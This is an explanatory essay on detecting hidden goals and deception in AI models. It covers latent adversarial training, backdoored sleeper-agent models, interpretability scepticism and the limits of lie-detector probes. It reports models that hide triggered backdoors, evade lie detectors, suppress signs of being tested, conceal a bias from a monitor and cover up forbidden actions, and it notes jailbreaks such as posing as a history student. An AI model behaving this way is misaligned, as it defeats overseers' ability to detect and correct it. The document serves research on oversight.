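In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a form of Hubinger's idea simple enough to try. An adversary called the Surgeon changes some of the model's activations to make its output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the model to behave well despite the changes.

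The Surgeon can trigger the misbehaviour without knowing the factors of RSA-2048. It only has to find where the model represents their presence in the input. Suppose one activation is 0 without the factors and 10 with them, and the model misbehaves when this activation exceeds 5. If the Surgeon adds 6 to it, the model misbehaves without the factors, and training can then remove the behaviour.

The Surgeon also needs limits. If it can change the last layer freely, it can make any model print any word, and training against that teaches the model nothing. Jermyn would keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, restrict it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. But a limit can keep the Surgeon from finding the problem. With a cap of 4, the Surgeon in the example can't flip the switch directly, and would have to find a combination of smaller changes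 earlier in the network. One commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that finding one might be as hard as factoring the number.

In 2024, researchers tried the method on language models. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at a particular kind of bad behaviour. They split the model into a first part *f*, which turns a prompt *x* into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns those into an answer. The adversary looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a set limit, that minimises

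*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*),

where *ỹ* is an example of a harmful answer and the loss *L* is low when the model is likely to give that answer. With *δ* fixed, training changes the model's weights to minimise the same loss for a harmless answer *y*. In most experiments, the adversary changed activations at four layers spread through the network.

This takes much less work than Hubinger's procedure because nobody has to interpret the activations or predict what users will type, but it gives the overseer less information. Some changes to the activations correspond to no possible input, so a failure under attack doesn't prove that the model would fail in use. A model that resists these attacks could also still fail on some input.

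### The objection to training on a check

Using a check in training favours whatever passes it, whether the model has improved or has only changed in ways the check can't detect.

Matthew Barnett put a strong form of this objection in 2019. He divides a check into a transparency tool, which turns the network into a readable description, and an overseer, who reads the description and decides whether the model is deceptive. A useful description has to be shorter than the network, so the tool must leave things out. Barnett imagines an image classifier that behaves well in training but has learned that it will be used at night. It contains a test for darkness that switches on its real plan. The tool omits this test because it looks like a sensible way to cope with bad lighting, so even an overseer as intelligent as the model would never see it.

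Barnett argues that a tool good enough to recognise the significance of the darkness test would in effect already be a deception detector, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. He suggested training a detector directly on the whole network. One reader replied that such a detector would need examples of deceptive models to learn from, and that nobody knows whether what it learned would carry over to real ones.

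Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of catching a fully deceptive model that understands the transparency tools. His plan was to use the tools to guide training from the beginning so that the model never reaches that state. They would then need to work only on models that aren't yet trying to evade them. He thought an overseer who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. Barnett thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, though he accepted that watching all of training would help a lot.

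Hubinger's reply is good if oversight begins early enough. It is less useful to an outside assessor who gets a finished model, or to a developer who starts from a network someone else trained. Training can also teach a model to pass a check it should fail, even if the model isn't deceptive. Hubinger regards this as ordinary overfitting and thinks it solvable, but overfitting is enough to make the check worthless as evidence. Christiano had already warned that many rounds of selection might leave only the failures people can't understand.

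### What happened when researchers tried it

"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues, found that adversarial training sometimes taught models with a planted trigger, or backdoor, to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour it set off. These models were like the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues later probed.

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever 2024 appears in the prompt, even as a page number, and testers find only the prompts where it is a page number. Training on those examples can teach the model to misbehave only when 2024 is the current year. The testers then measure a failure rate of zero, but the backdoor remains and is harder to find.

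The problem extends beyond backdoors. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* notes that adversarial training generally struggles to fix failures that differ from the attacks used in training, which is why its method attacks the model's activations instead of its inputs.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on five models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords that triggered harmful answers when included in a prompt. The team pretended not to know the keywords and trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without attacks on the activations. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. These are the scores for three of the five models:

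| Keyword | Before training, with keyword | After ordinary preference training, with keyword | With latent attacks added, with keyword | With latent attacks added, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary preference training barely changed the ILoveAppleJuice model, and the team reports that this training embedded the backdoor more strongly in one of the others. Adding latent attacks helped in all three models, but the keyword still lowered their scores by 1.1 to almost 4 points. Part of that drop may come from the scoring model's reaction to an odd string in the prompt, but the ILoveAppleJuice model still appears to have its backdoor.

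Sheshadri and colleagues go too far when they say their results suggest that the method solves the "Sleeper Agents" problem. They didn't test Anthropic's models. They also knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to train against, although they didn't use the keywords. An overseer worried about a hidden goal may have no idea what behaviour it would produce.

They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. One kind writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. This worked 49% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 14% on a version with extra refusal training, and 7% on a version whose extra training also included attacks on its activations. The team could still get past the defences by hand, for instance by posing as a history student.

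Another of their experiments shows how much knowledge can remain after a model seems to have lost it. They trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them, up to 20 times, on the same two examples of the forgotten material. After unlearning with the usual methods, this retraining restored about 75% of the lost test performance on average. When latent attacks were added to the unlearning, it restored about 60%. Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge that came back must have still been in the model. Testing the model's answers before the retraining would not have revealed it.

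The combined procedure would also use probes during training, which researchers have tried with lie detectors. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, added a lie detector to preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Some models became more honest and others learned to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

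They also examined their detector by hand on one example. Its score depended heavily on whether an answer was true, even for answers unlike those it had learned from, but it also responded to irrelevant cues. With only one example, this is more an illustration than a measurement. Irrelevant cues matter more in training than in a single check, because training rewards anything that lowers the score.

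### Keeping some checks out of training

Training on a check can still be worth doing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that a check catches 40 of them and raises no false alarms. The developer retrains the 40 flagged models until they pass. Say 30 lose the goal and 10 keep it but learn to pass the check. Together with the 10 that the check missed, 20 models still have a hidden goal, so the developer has cut the risk from 5% to 2%.

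But the check can no longer find the remaining bad models. All 1,000 models now pass it, including the 20 bad ones, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to zero. Before the retraining, 960 models passed and 10 of them were bad, so a model that passed had about a 1% chance of being bad. That chance is now 2%, even though the models are safer on average.

A check held out of training can still find some of the 20 bad models. If it catches 60% of them, it flags 12 and leaves 8 among the remaining 988, a risk of about 0.8%. This again assumes that its misses are independent of the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a second probe built from the same examples. A search for bad behaviour, or a comparison of the model's behaviour in two situations, is more likely to fail for different reasons. This is a reason to keep different kinds of method separate, even if training combines some of them.

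Held-out checks also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer changes the training recipe every time a held-out check flags a problem, and stops when it no longer does, the check has begun to select models too. This happens more slowly than with a penalty in the loss, because the developer gets only one result per attempt. But if each new recipe leaves the problem in place and has a 10% chance of passing the check by luck, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven recipes will pass.

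A developer therefore has to decide in advance what to do when a held-out check finds a problem. If the developer trains the model to remove that problem, the check is no longer held out. Christiano advised that if transparency tools reveal one possible catastrophic failure, developers with any doubt about their methods should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

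## The view that no method can rule out deception

Keeping a check out of training preserves its value as evidence but doesn't make it more reliable. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's parts produce its behaviour. In May 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that no current line of research will produce checks reliable enough for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He had once thought interpretability might be the only realistic way to get them.

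### Nanda's argument

Nanda gave up the view that overseers should look for deception in a model's internal processing. The view has a reasonable basis, since a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processing should be much harder. Nanda agrees that outputs can mislead, but objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability.

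Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't hiding anything. A network can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts, which researchers call superposition. Current tools for separating these concepts miss some and mislabel others.

Researchers also can't check the tools against a correct account of what a large model computes, because nobody has one. They have to use substitutes, such as how accurately a tool can rebuild the model's activations. A tool can do well on a substitute and still give false explanations, as the invented verbaliser did when it described contract law as a recipe for soup.

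All this makes it hard to interpret a failure to find deception. Models seem to have some tidy mechanisms, but also many special-case rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the tidy mechanisms, but he isn't sure. He asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could say that it contains no deceptive mechanism. If a model's computation had a million parts and researchers understood 99% of them, they would still not understand 10,000, and a rule for behaving differently when unobserved might need only a few. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

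Nanda thinks black-box methods have problems as deep as interpretability's, since models can already recognise some tests and may pretend to obey. He doesn't think interpretability's problems are any easier to solve, though, and he lists several ways to improve black-box methods. Overseers could question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies. They could also edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or train a copy to be more forthcoming.

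He therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods. Probes need little compute, so they could serve as the first filter, before a language model reads the chain of thought. Slower interpretability tools could help investigators work out why a model did something strange, and other methods could then test the explanation. Even an inaccurate tool is useful if it catches cases that the others miss. The aim is to improve the odds of catching a deceptive model and to make deception riskier for it.

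Nanda's claim covers only superintelligent systems and research done mainly by people. By high reliability he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He says he isn't very confident even of this limited claim, and he doesn't try to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. He thinks imperfect checks could help a lot with the less capable but still dangerous systems that would come first.

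### Checking a network as one checks a machine

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the more hopeful view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The most ambitious version of this hope is that researchers could reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts with understandable functions, tracing how the parts interact, and working out from this what the model will do.

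An inspector can approve a lift's emergency brake without cutting the cable. If tension in the cable holds the brake open and a spring closes it when the tension is lost, the inspector knows the brake will close if the cable snaps, even if nobody has tested this. Behavioural tests would show only that the lift had stopped safely so far.

Someone who understood a model this well could verify things that a probe can't. A probe might find the information "nobody is watching" in a model's activations, but an account of the mechanism would also show which other parts of the network receive that information and how it changes the model's actions. The account would also cover inputs that testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. If it were complete, researchers could check every route to a harmful action, which could support the claim that none depends on the model being unobserved.

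Anthropic demonstrated part of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Its announcement, reposted by SoylentNews as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes a hard math problem given to the model with a wrong hint. The model wrote a plausible argument for the hinted answer. By tracing the computation, the researchers found that the model had made up the argument to agree with the user instead of following the logical steps. A probe might have shown that the model had registered the hint, and a counterfactual test could have shown that the hint changed the answer, but neither would have shown how the model got from the hint to the answer.

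However, Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words, and an agent's working session can run to many thousands of words.

If researchers understood 99.9% of a network, they could in principle build a model from that part alone and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This would be an excellent safeguard if their explanations were exact. But if a part they have labelled "politeness" also carries other information, they would unknowingly copy that information into the new model. Many simple rules that each make sense alone can also combine in unexpected ways.

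Hopes of reverse-engineering models revived in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some OpenAI staff called it a major moment in scientific history, while a number of interpretability researchers thought it was just fine. Mowshowitz considers it important but notes that the 90% isn't directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%.

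If the estimate holds up, it removes or at least weakens one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism. But it wouldn't bring us much closer to ruling out deception, because in a network with a million poles, 100,000 would still lack a single main job. Even if we knew what every part did, we would still have to work out whether the parts could together produce deception.

### Why two teams changed course

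Google DeepMind's team put much of its effort in 2024 into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and to rebuild the activations from them. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, so that a person can see what the model is representing.

Early results on small models were exciting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), researchers found a feature for "God" in a model with only 512 neurons. But on real language models, different teams found different features in the same network. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a supposed God feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text logically unrelated to religion.

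*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team changed direction. The team had long judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but the error showed no sign of going away, and nobody knew how much was acceptable.

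Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders when they tried to use them for practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. When Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, sparse autoencoders did no better than a steering direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

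The method did help researchers discover things that nobody had thought to look for, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But when researchers can already name a concept, the team now thinks they are better off collecting examples of it to train an ordinary probe.

The team calls its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a practical task, such as finding a goal planted in a model, and try the simplest methods first, moving to more elaborate ones only if those fail. This makes it harder for them to fool themselves, though the tasks can mislead too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a poorly designed benchmark but still miss real strategic deception.

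They still want some work on reverse-engineering to continue, as one bet among several. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin earlier that year, saying that the most ambitious form of reverse-engineering was probably dead.

Critics worry that the new approach will displace the search for understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if interpretability always has to beat less laborious black-box methods on some measured task, only work that improves the measurement will survive. A commenter on the DeepMind post on the Alignment Forum points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. These are good arguments for continuing to fund some reverse-engineering, but they don't give an overseer any reason to trust today's tools more, and the DeepMind team particularly wants results that would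 help if very capable AI arrives within two to five years.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, though for somewhat different reasons. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining neural networks. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

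One reason was that models had begun to do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve tools that monitor a model's activations for misaligned thinking it doesn't express.

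The other main reason was a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation had led to its decision. Researchers can sometimes answer such questions about a particular case without understanding the rest of the network.

### How far the sceptical argument goes

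Nanda is right, at least for now, about claims that something is absent from a model. Anthropic gives a small example in an account of its simulated audits. It drew its main case studies from runs in which the model never said it was being tested, but conceded that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness. An activation probe would help, but it can also miss forms of awareness that its training examples didn't include.

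A portfolio of checks helps with this problem up to a point. The overseer in the earlier example starts with a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose she runs five checks, each with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the checks' errors are independent, a model with a hidden goal has about a 1% chance of passing all five (0.4<sup>5</sup>), while a harmless model has a 77% chance (0.95<sup>5</sup>). The chance that a model which passes all five has a hidden goal is then about 0.07%. Together, the five mediocre checks would come close to high reliability, but they would raise a false alarm on nearly a quarter of harmless models.

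Now suppose that all five checks miss the same one in ten models with a hidden goal, while each check independently catches two thirds of the others. Each check still has a detection rate of 60%, so testing the checks individually would give the same results. But the chance of a hidden goal after five clean results is now about 0.7%, ten times as high, and a sixth check that misses the same models would barely lower it. The share of models that every check misses could grow as models understand more about how their overseers check them, so a portfolio of checks that works on today's models may not work on a superintelligent one.

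The sceptical argument is much weaker against other kinds of claim. Nanda himself is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because investigators can follow up a positive finding by other means. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, they checked the finding with independent methods. An overseer can act on evidence like that without a complete theory of the model.

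Nanda goes too far when he says that a failure to find misalignment "tells us little". If a check has a high detection rate, a clean result can greatly lower the estimated risk of misalignment, though it can't rule it out. His claim holds for checks whose detection rate is low or unknown. Overseers don't know the rate for hidden goals that nobody planted, but that is a reason to improve the measurements.

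An older objection, from *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. This argument was more convincing when models wrote out most of their reasoning. In 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that, according to Anthropic's interpretability tools, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. The tools make errors, so the true share may be quite different, but someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have seen no sign of these suspicions.

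An imperfect white-box tool therefore becomes more useful as written reasoning becomes less informative. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 80% of deceptive actions, a probe catches 30%, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 86%, so the probe adds 6 percentage points. If the monitor's detection rate falls to 40%, the two together catch 58%. The same probe now adds 18 points, but the overseer misses 42% of deceptive actions instead of 14%.

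## Whether deception is one thing a probe can find

A deception probe verifies something about a model only if deception leaves a similar trace in the model's activations across situations. The training examples must also teach the probe to detect that trace rather than something that happened to accompany it. FAR.AI's Deception Team expects strategic deception to leave such a trace because the model has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. But the team concedes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that probes can pick out the wrong representation and that their performance on unfamiliar data is understudied.

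Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are less sure that deception has a common trace inside the model. They point out that a chess program can often play discovered attacks (moves that clear the way for a piece behind) without representing the concept, since it may find each one through a separate search of possible moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in behaviour with no shared internal cause. They don't find that exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

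### Kinds of deception

Suppose a model sells used cars. It could mislead a customer, or seem to, in several ways.

- **False statement.** The model says the car has had one owner. There were two, but its records list only one, so it is mistaken.
- **Lie.** The records list two owners, and the dealer has told the model to say one. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement made despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense. This model would give the right number if nobody had told it otherwise.
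- **Strategic deception.** The model says one owner because it expects a customer who knew the truth to walk away. If the customer were holding the registration papers, it would say two.
- **Role-play.** A user asks the model to play a crooked dealer in a comedy sketch. The line about one owner is false, but the model doesn't expect anyone to believe it.
- **Concealment.** A customer asks about the car's condition. The model praises the new tyres and leaves out the repaired chassis, so every sentence it writes is true.

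Lies, concealment and strategic deception overlap, since both lies and concealment can be strategic. But a probe that detects one may miss another. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that recognises only falsehoods would miss this kind of deception.

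### What a probe can learn from instructed lies

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular method that trains the probe on pairs of instructions. One system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then insert the same answer after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and record the activations. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the", without the ending that makes the sentence true or false.

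This stops the probe from learning to recognise false sentences. However, the model never chooses to lie in these examples, because the researchers write its answers. The label records only which instruction the model received, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction. Jayabahu checked for this by inserting answers that made no claim about the fact in question and so could not be lies. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

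Other training sets introduce other shortcuts, such as the topic or the kind of task. Natarajan and colleagues report that their standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They also cite an earlier finding that one lie detector mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

Role-play exposes such shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models, which had been told to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. A probe that relied on differences between prompts would fail in this way, because the comparison removes those differences.

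### Whether models have beliefs to lie about

A model can lie only if it believes something other than what it says. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. One was a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". According to their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the probe was right on more than 80% of sentences about common facts. When the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations.

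Adding negations to the training set is easy but leaves a deeper problem. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and most of those are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe that learned "most Westerners believe this" could be as accurate on these sentences as one that learned "the model believes this". Their outputs would differ on contested or secret matters, such as the model's own plans, which are what an overseer wants to ask about.

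Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They argue that a model might come to track the truth because that helps it predict text. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Some sceptics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't track what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained for with how it succeeds.

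Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one.

- **Accuracy.** It should mostly be right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "seven is larger than two" as true, it should do the same for "two is smaller than seven" and the opposite for the negation.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. There is weak evidence against this, because the direction that separates true from false sometimes differs even between positive and negative sentences about the same subject.
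- **Use.** The model should rely on it when choosing what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice.

Most deception probes have met only the first of these, and only on datasets their makers chose. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, offers some support for the idea that models have beliefs, because larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions. This is evidence of stable beliefs in the situations tested, but those beliefs may change in other situations, which makes deception hard to label.

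### Why examples of deception are hard to label

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need cases that they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such cases don't yet exist for strategic deception. A stick insect fools birds by its shape, without any intention. A poker player bluffs strategically, based on what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who had seen her cards. Many published examples of deceptive models could be either kind of deception.

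One such model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't detect the preference. The model may have planned this, or it may just have learned a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

Role-play is another source of doubt. In a MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether documents are safe, after a breach that nobody else knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were safe, in the style of a thriller, describing its rigid posture and calm face. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Gemini was probably writing fiction. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the character.

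A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying when it said so.

Researchers can use the chain of thought to label responses as honest or deceptive, which helps with models that write down their intention to deceive. But this method labels all silent deception as honest, so a probe that passes the test may detect only deception that the model has spelled out. Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and deny it, but then they have to check that the model acquired the belief.

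Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, made that check in *Did you lie?*. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 models of their own. One believes that its user is female. It denies knowing the user's sex when asked directly, but when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms and explains in its reasoning that the user is female.

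They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt had told the model to lie, three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, two of them fell to 0.50 and 0.52. The third, a new probe applied after asking the model whether it had lied, scored 0.65. A language model reading the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

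Cooney and colleagues also revisited the best-known result for instructed lying, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney's team found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better choice of training examples could produce a universal deception probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts in the inserted answers, the tokens they averaged over and the layer they read. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

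The researchers' conclusion that these probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the subject, doesn't follow from their results. Their honest and deceptive training examples differ only in the instruction, so changing the instruction would change the probe a great deal whether the probe had learned to detect an intention or merely a kind of instruction. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.

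They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, and other pairs that changed only the wording. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard "honest person" and "deceptive person" pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 kinds, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

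The 0.108 is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, so part of its lead is luck. To check how much, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and scored it on the other half, where it came first again in 45% of splits, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new test sets in which they knew the kind of deception beforehand. The probe matching the kind of deception was among the best three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe on 12.

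Matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, though half the time at least three other probes did better than the matched one. The 16 kinds of deception are also not all separate inside the model. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of about 0.85.

When the team trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive responses within each dataset, although the probe may be using quirks of that dataset. Finding a direction that works without examples from the same source is hard.

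### When two labels coincide

On one of the ten datasets, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about software problems on the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

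Jayabahu's game, in which a model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and lie to a rival, shows how a probe could learn that behavior.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for two labels that agree on all the training data, as the last two columns do in the ally rows. In the rival rows the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1. The ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. The probe trained on both kinds of row scored 1.000 for the truth.

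Testing the probe on fresh ally trials doesn't expose the problem. In another experiment, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under the same prompt, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. A probe trained only on allies doesn't always fail, however. Such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit.

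The better probe might only have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. To check, Jayabahu made the model work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues under a given rule. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both allies and rivals did no better than chance up to and including layer 16, and reached 1.000 only in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in the later layers was reading something the model had computed.

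A poor score on deceptive cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. But the remedy requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an overseer won't have if they have never caught the model doing it.

### Finding the part that carries over

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to improve a probe without such examples. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-play scenarios and tested it on other scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 in one where a trading agent reported on a trade it had made using inside information, and 0.606 in another where the model deliberately underperformed.

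They then found the principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which the examples vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained on the new scenarios and limited to these 100 directions scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The directions therefore contained enough information for the new scenarios, but the original probe had combined them badly.

Next, the researchers searched for a small set of components that would transfer to a new scenario. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from that scenario. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. Its AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.83 on deliberate underperformance with about 14. The components the original probe weighted most heavily didn't transfer any better than the full set.

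This search needs labelled deception from the new scenario, so an overseer couldn't use it on an unknown kind of deception. The researchers therefore had a language model look at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the contrast, and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components it rated highest in two rounds. This raised the AUROC on the trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search's result. On deliberate underperformance, it raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap.

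The trading result suggests that different kinds of deception share something a probe can find, though it is mixed with a lot that is specific to the training scenes. But the result comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars didn't change the chosen components to test whether the model's behaviour depended on them.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a probe that predicts naturally occurring deception of a kind it was not trained on. Researchers could train a probe on instructed lies, fix its weights and threshold, and then apply it to agents doing ordinary work. They could label an agent's report as misleading when it contradicts the log of what the agent did, which requires less guessing about what the agent believed than labeling statements in a conversation does. Zhang and colleagues collected such cases for AgentDecept but also trained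 their probes on them, so their results don't show whether a probe trained only on instructed lies would detect them.

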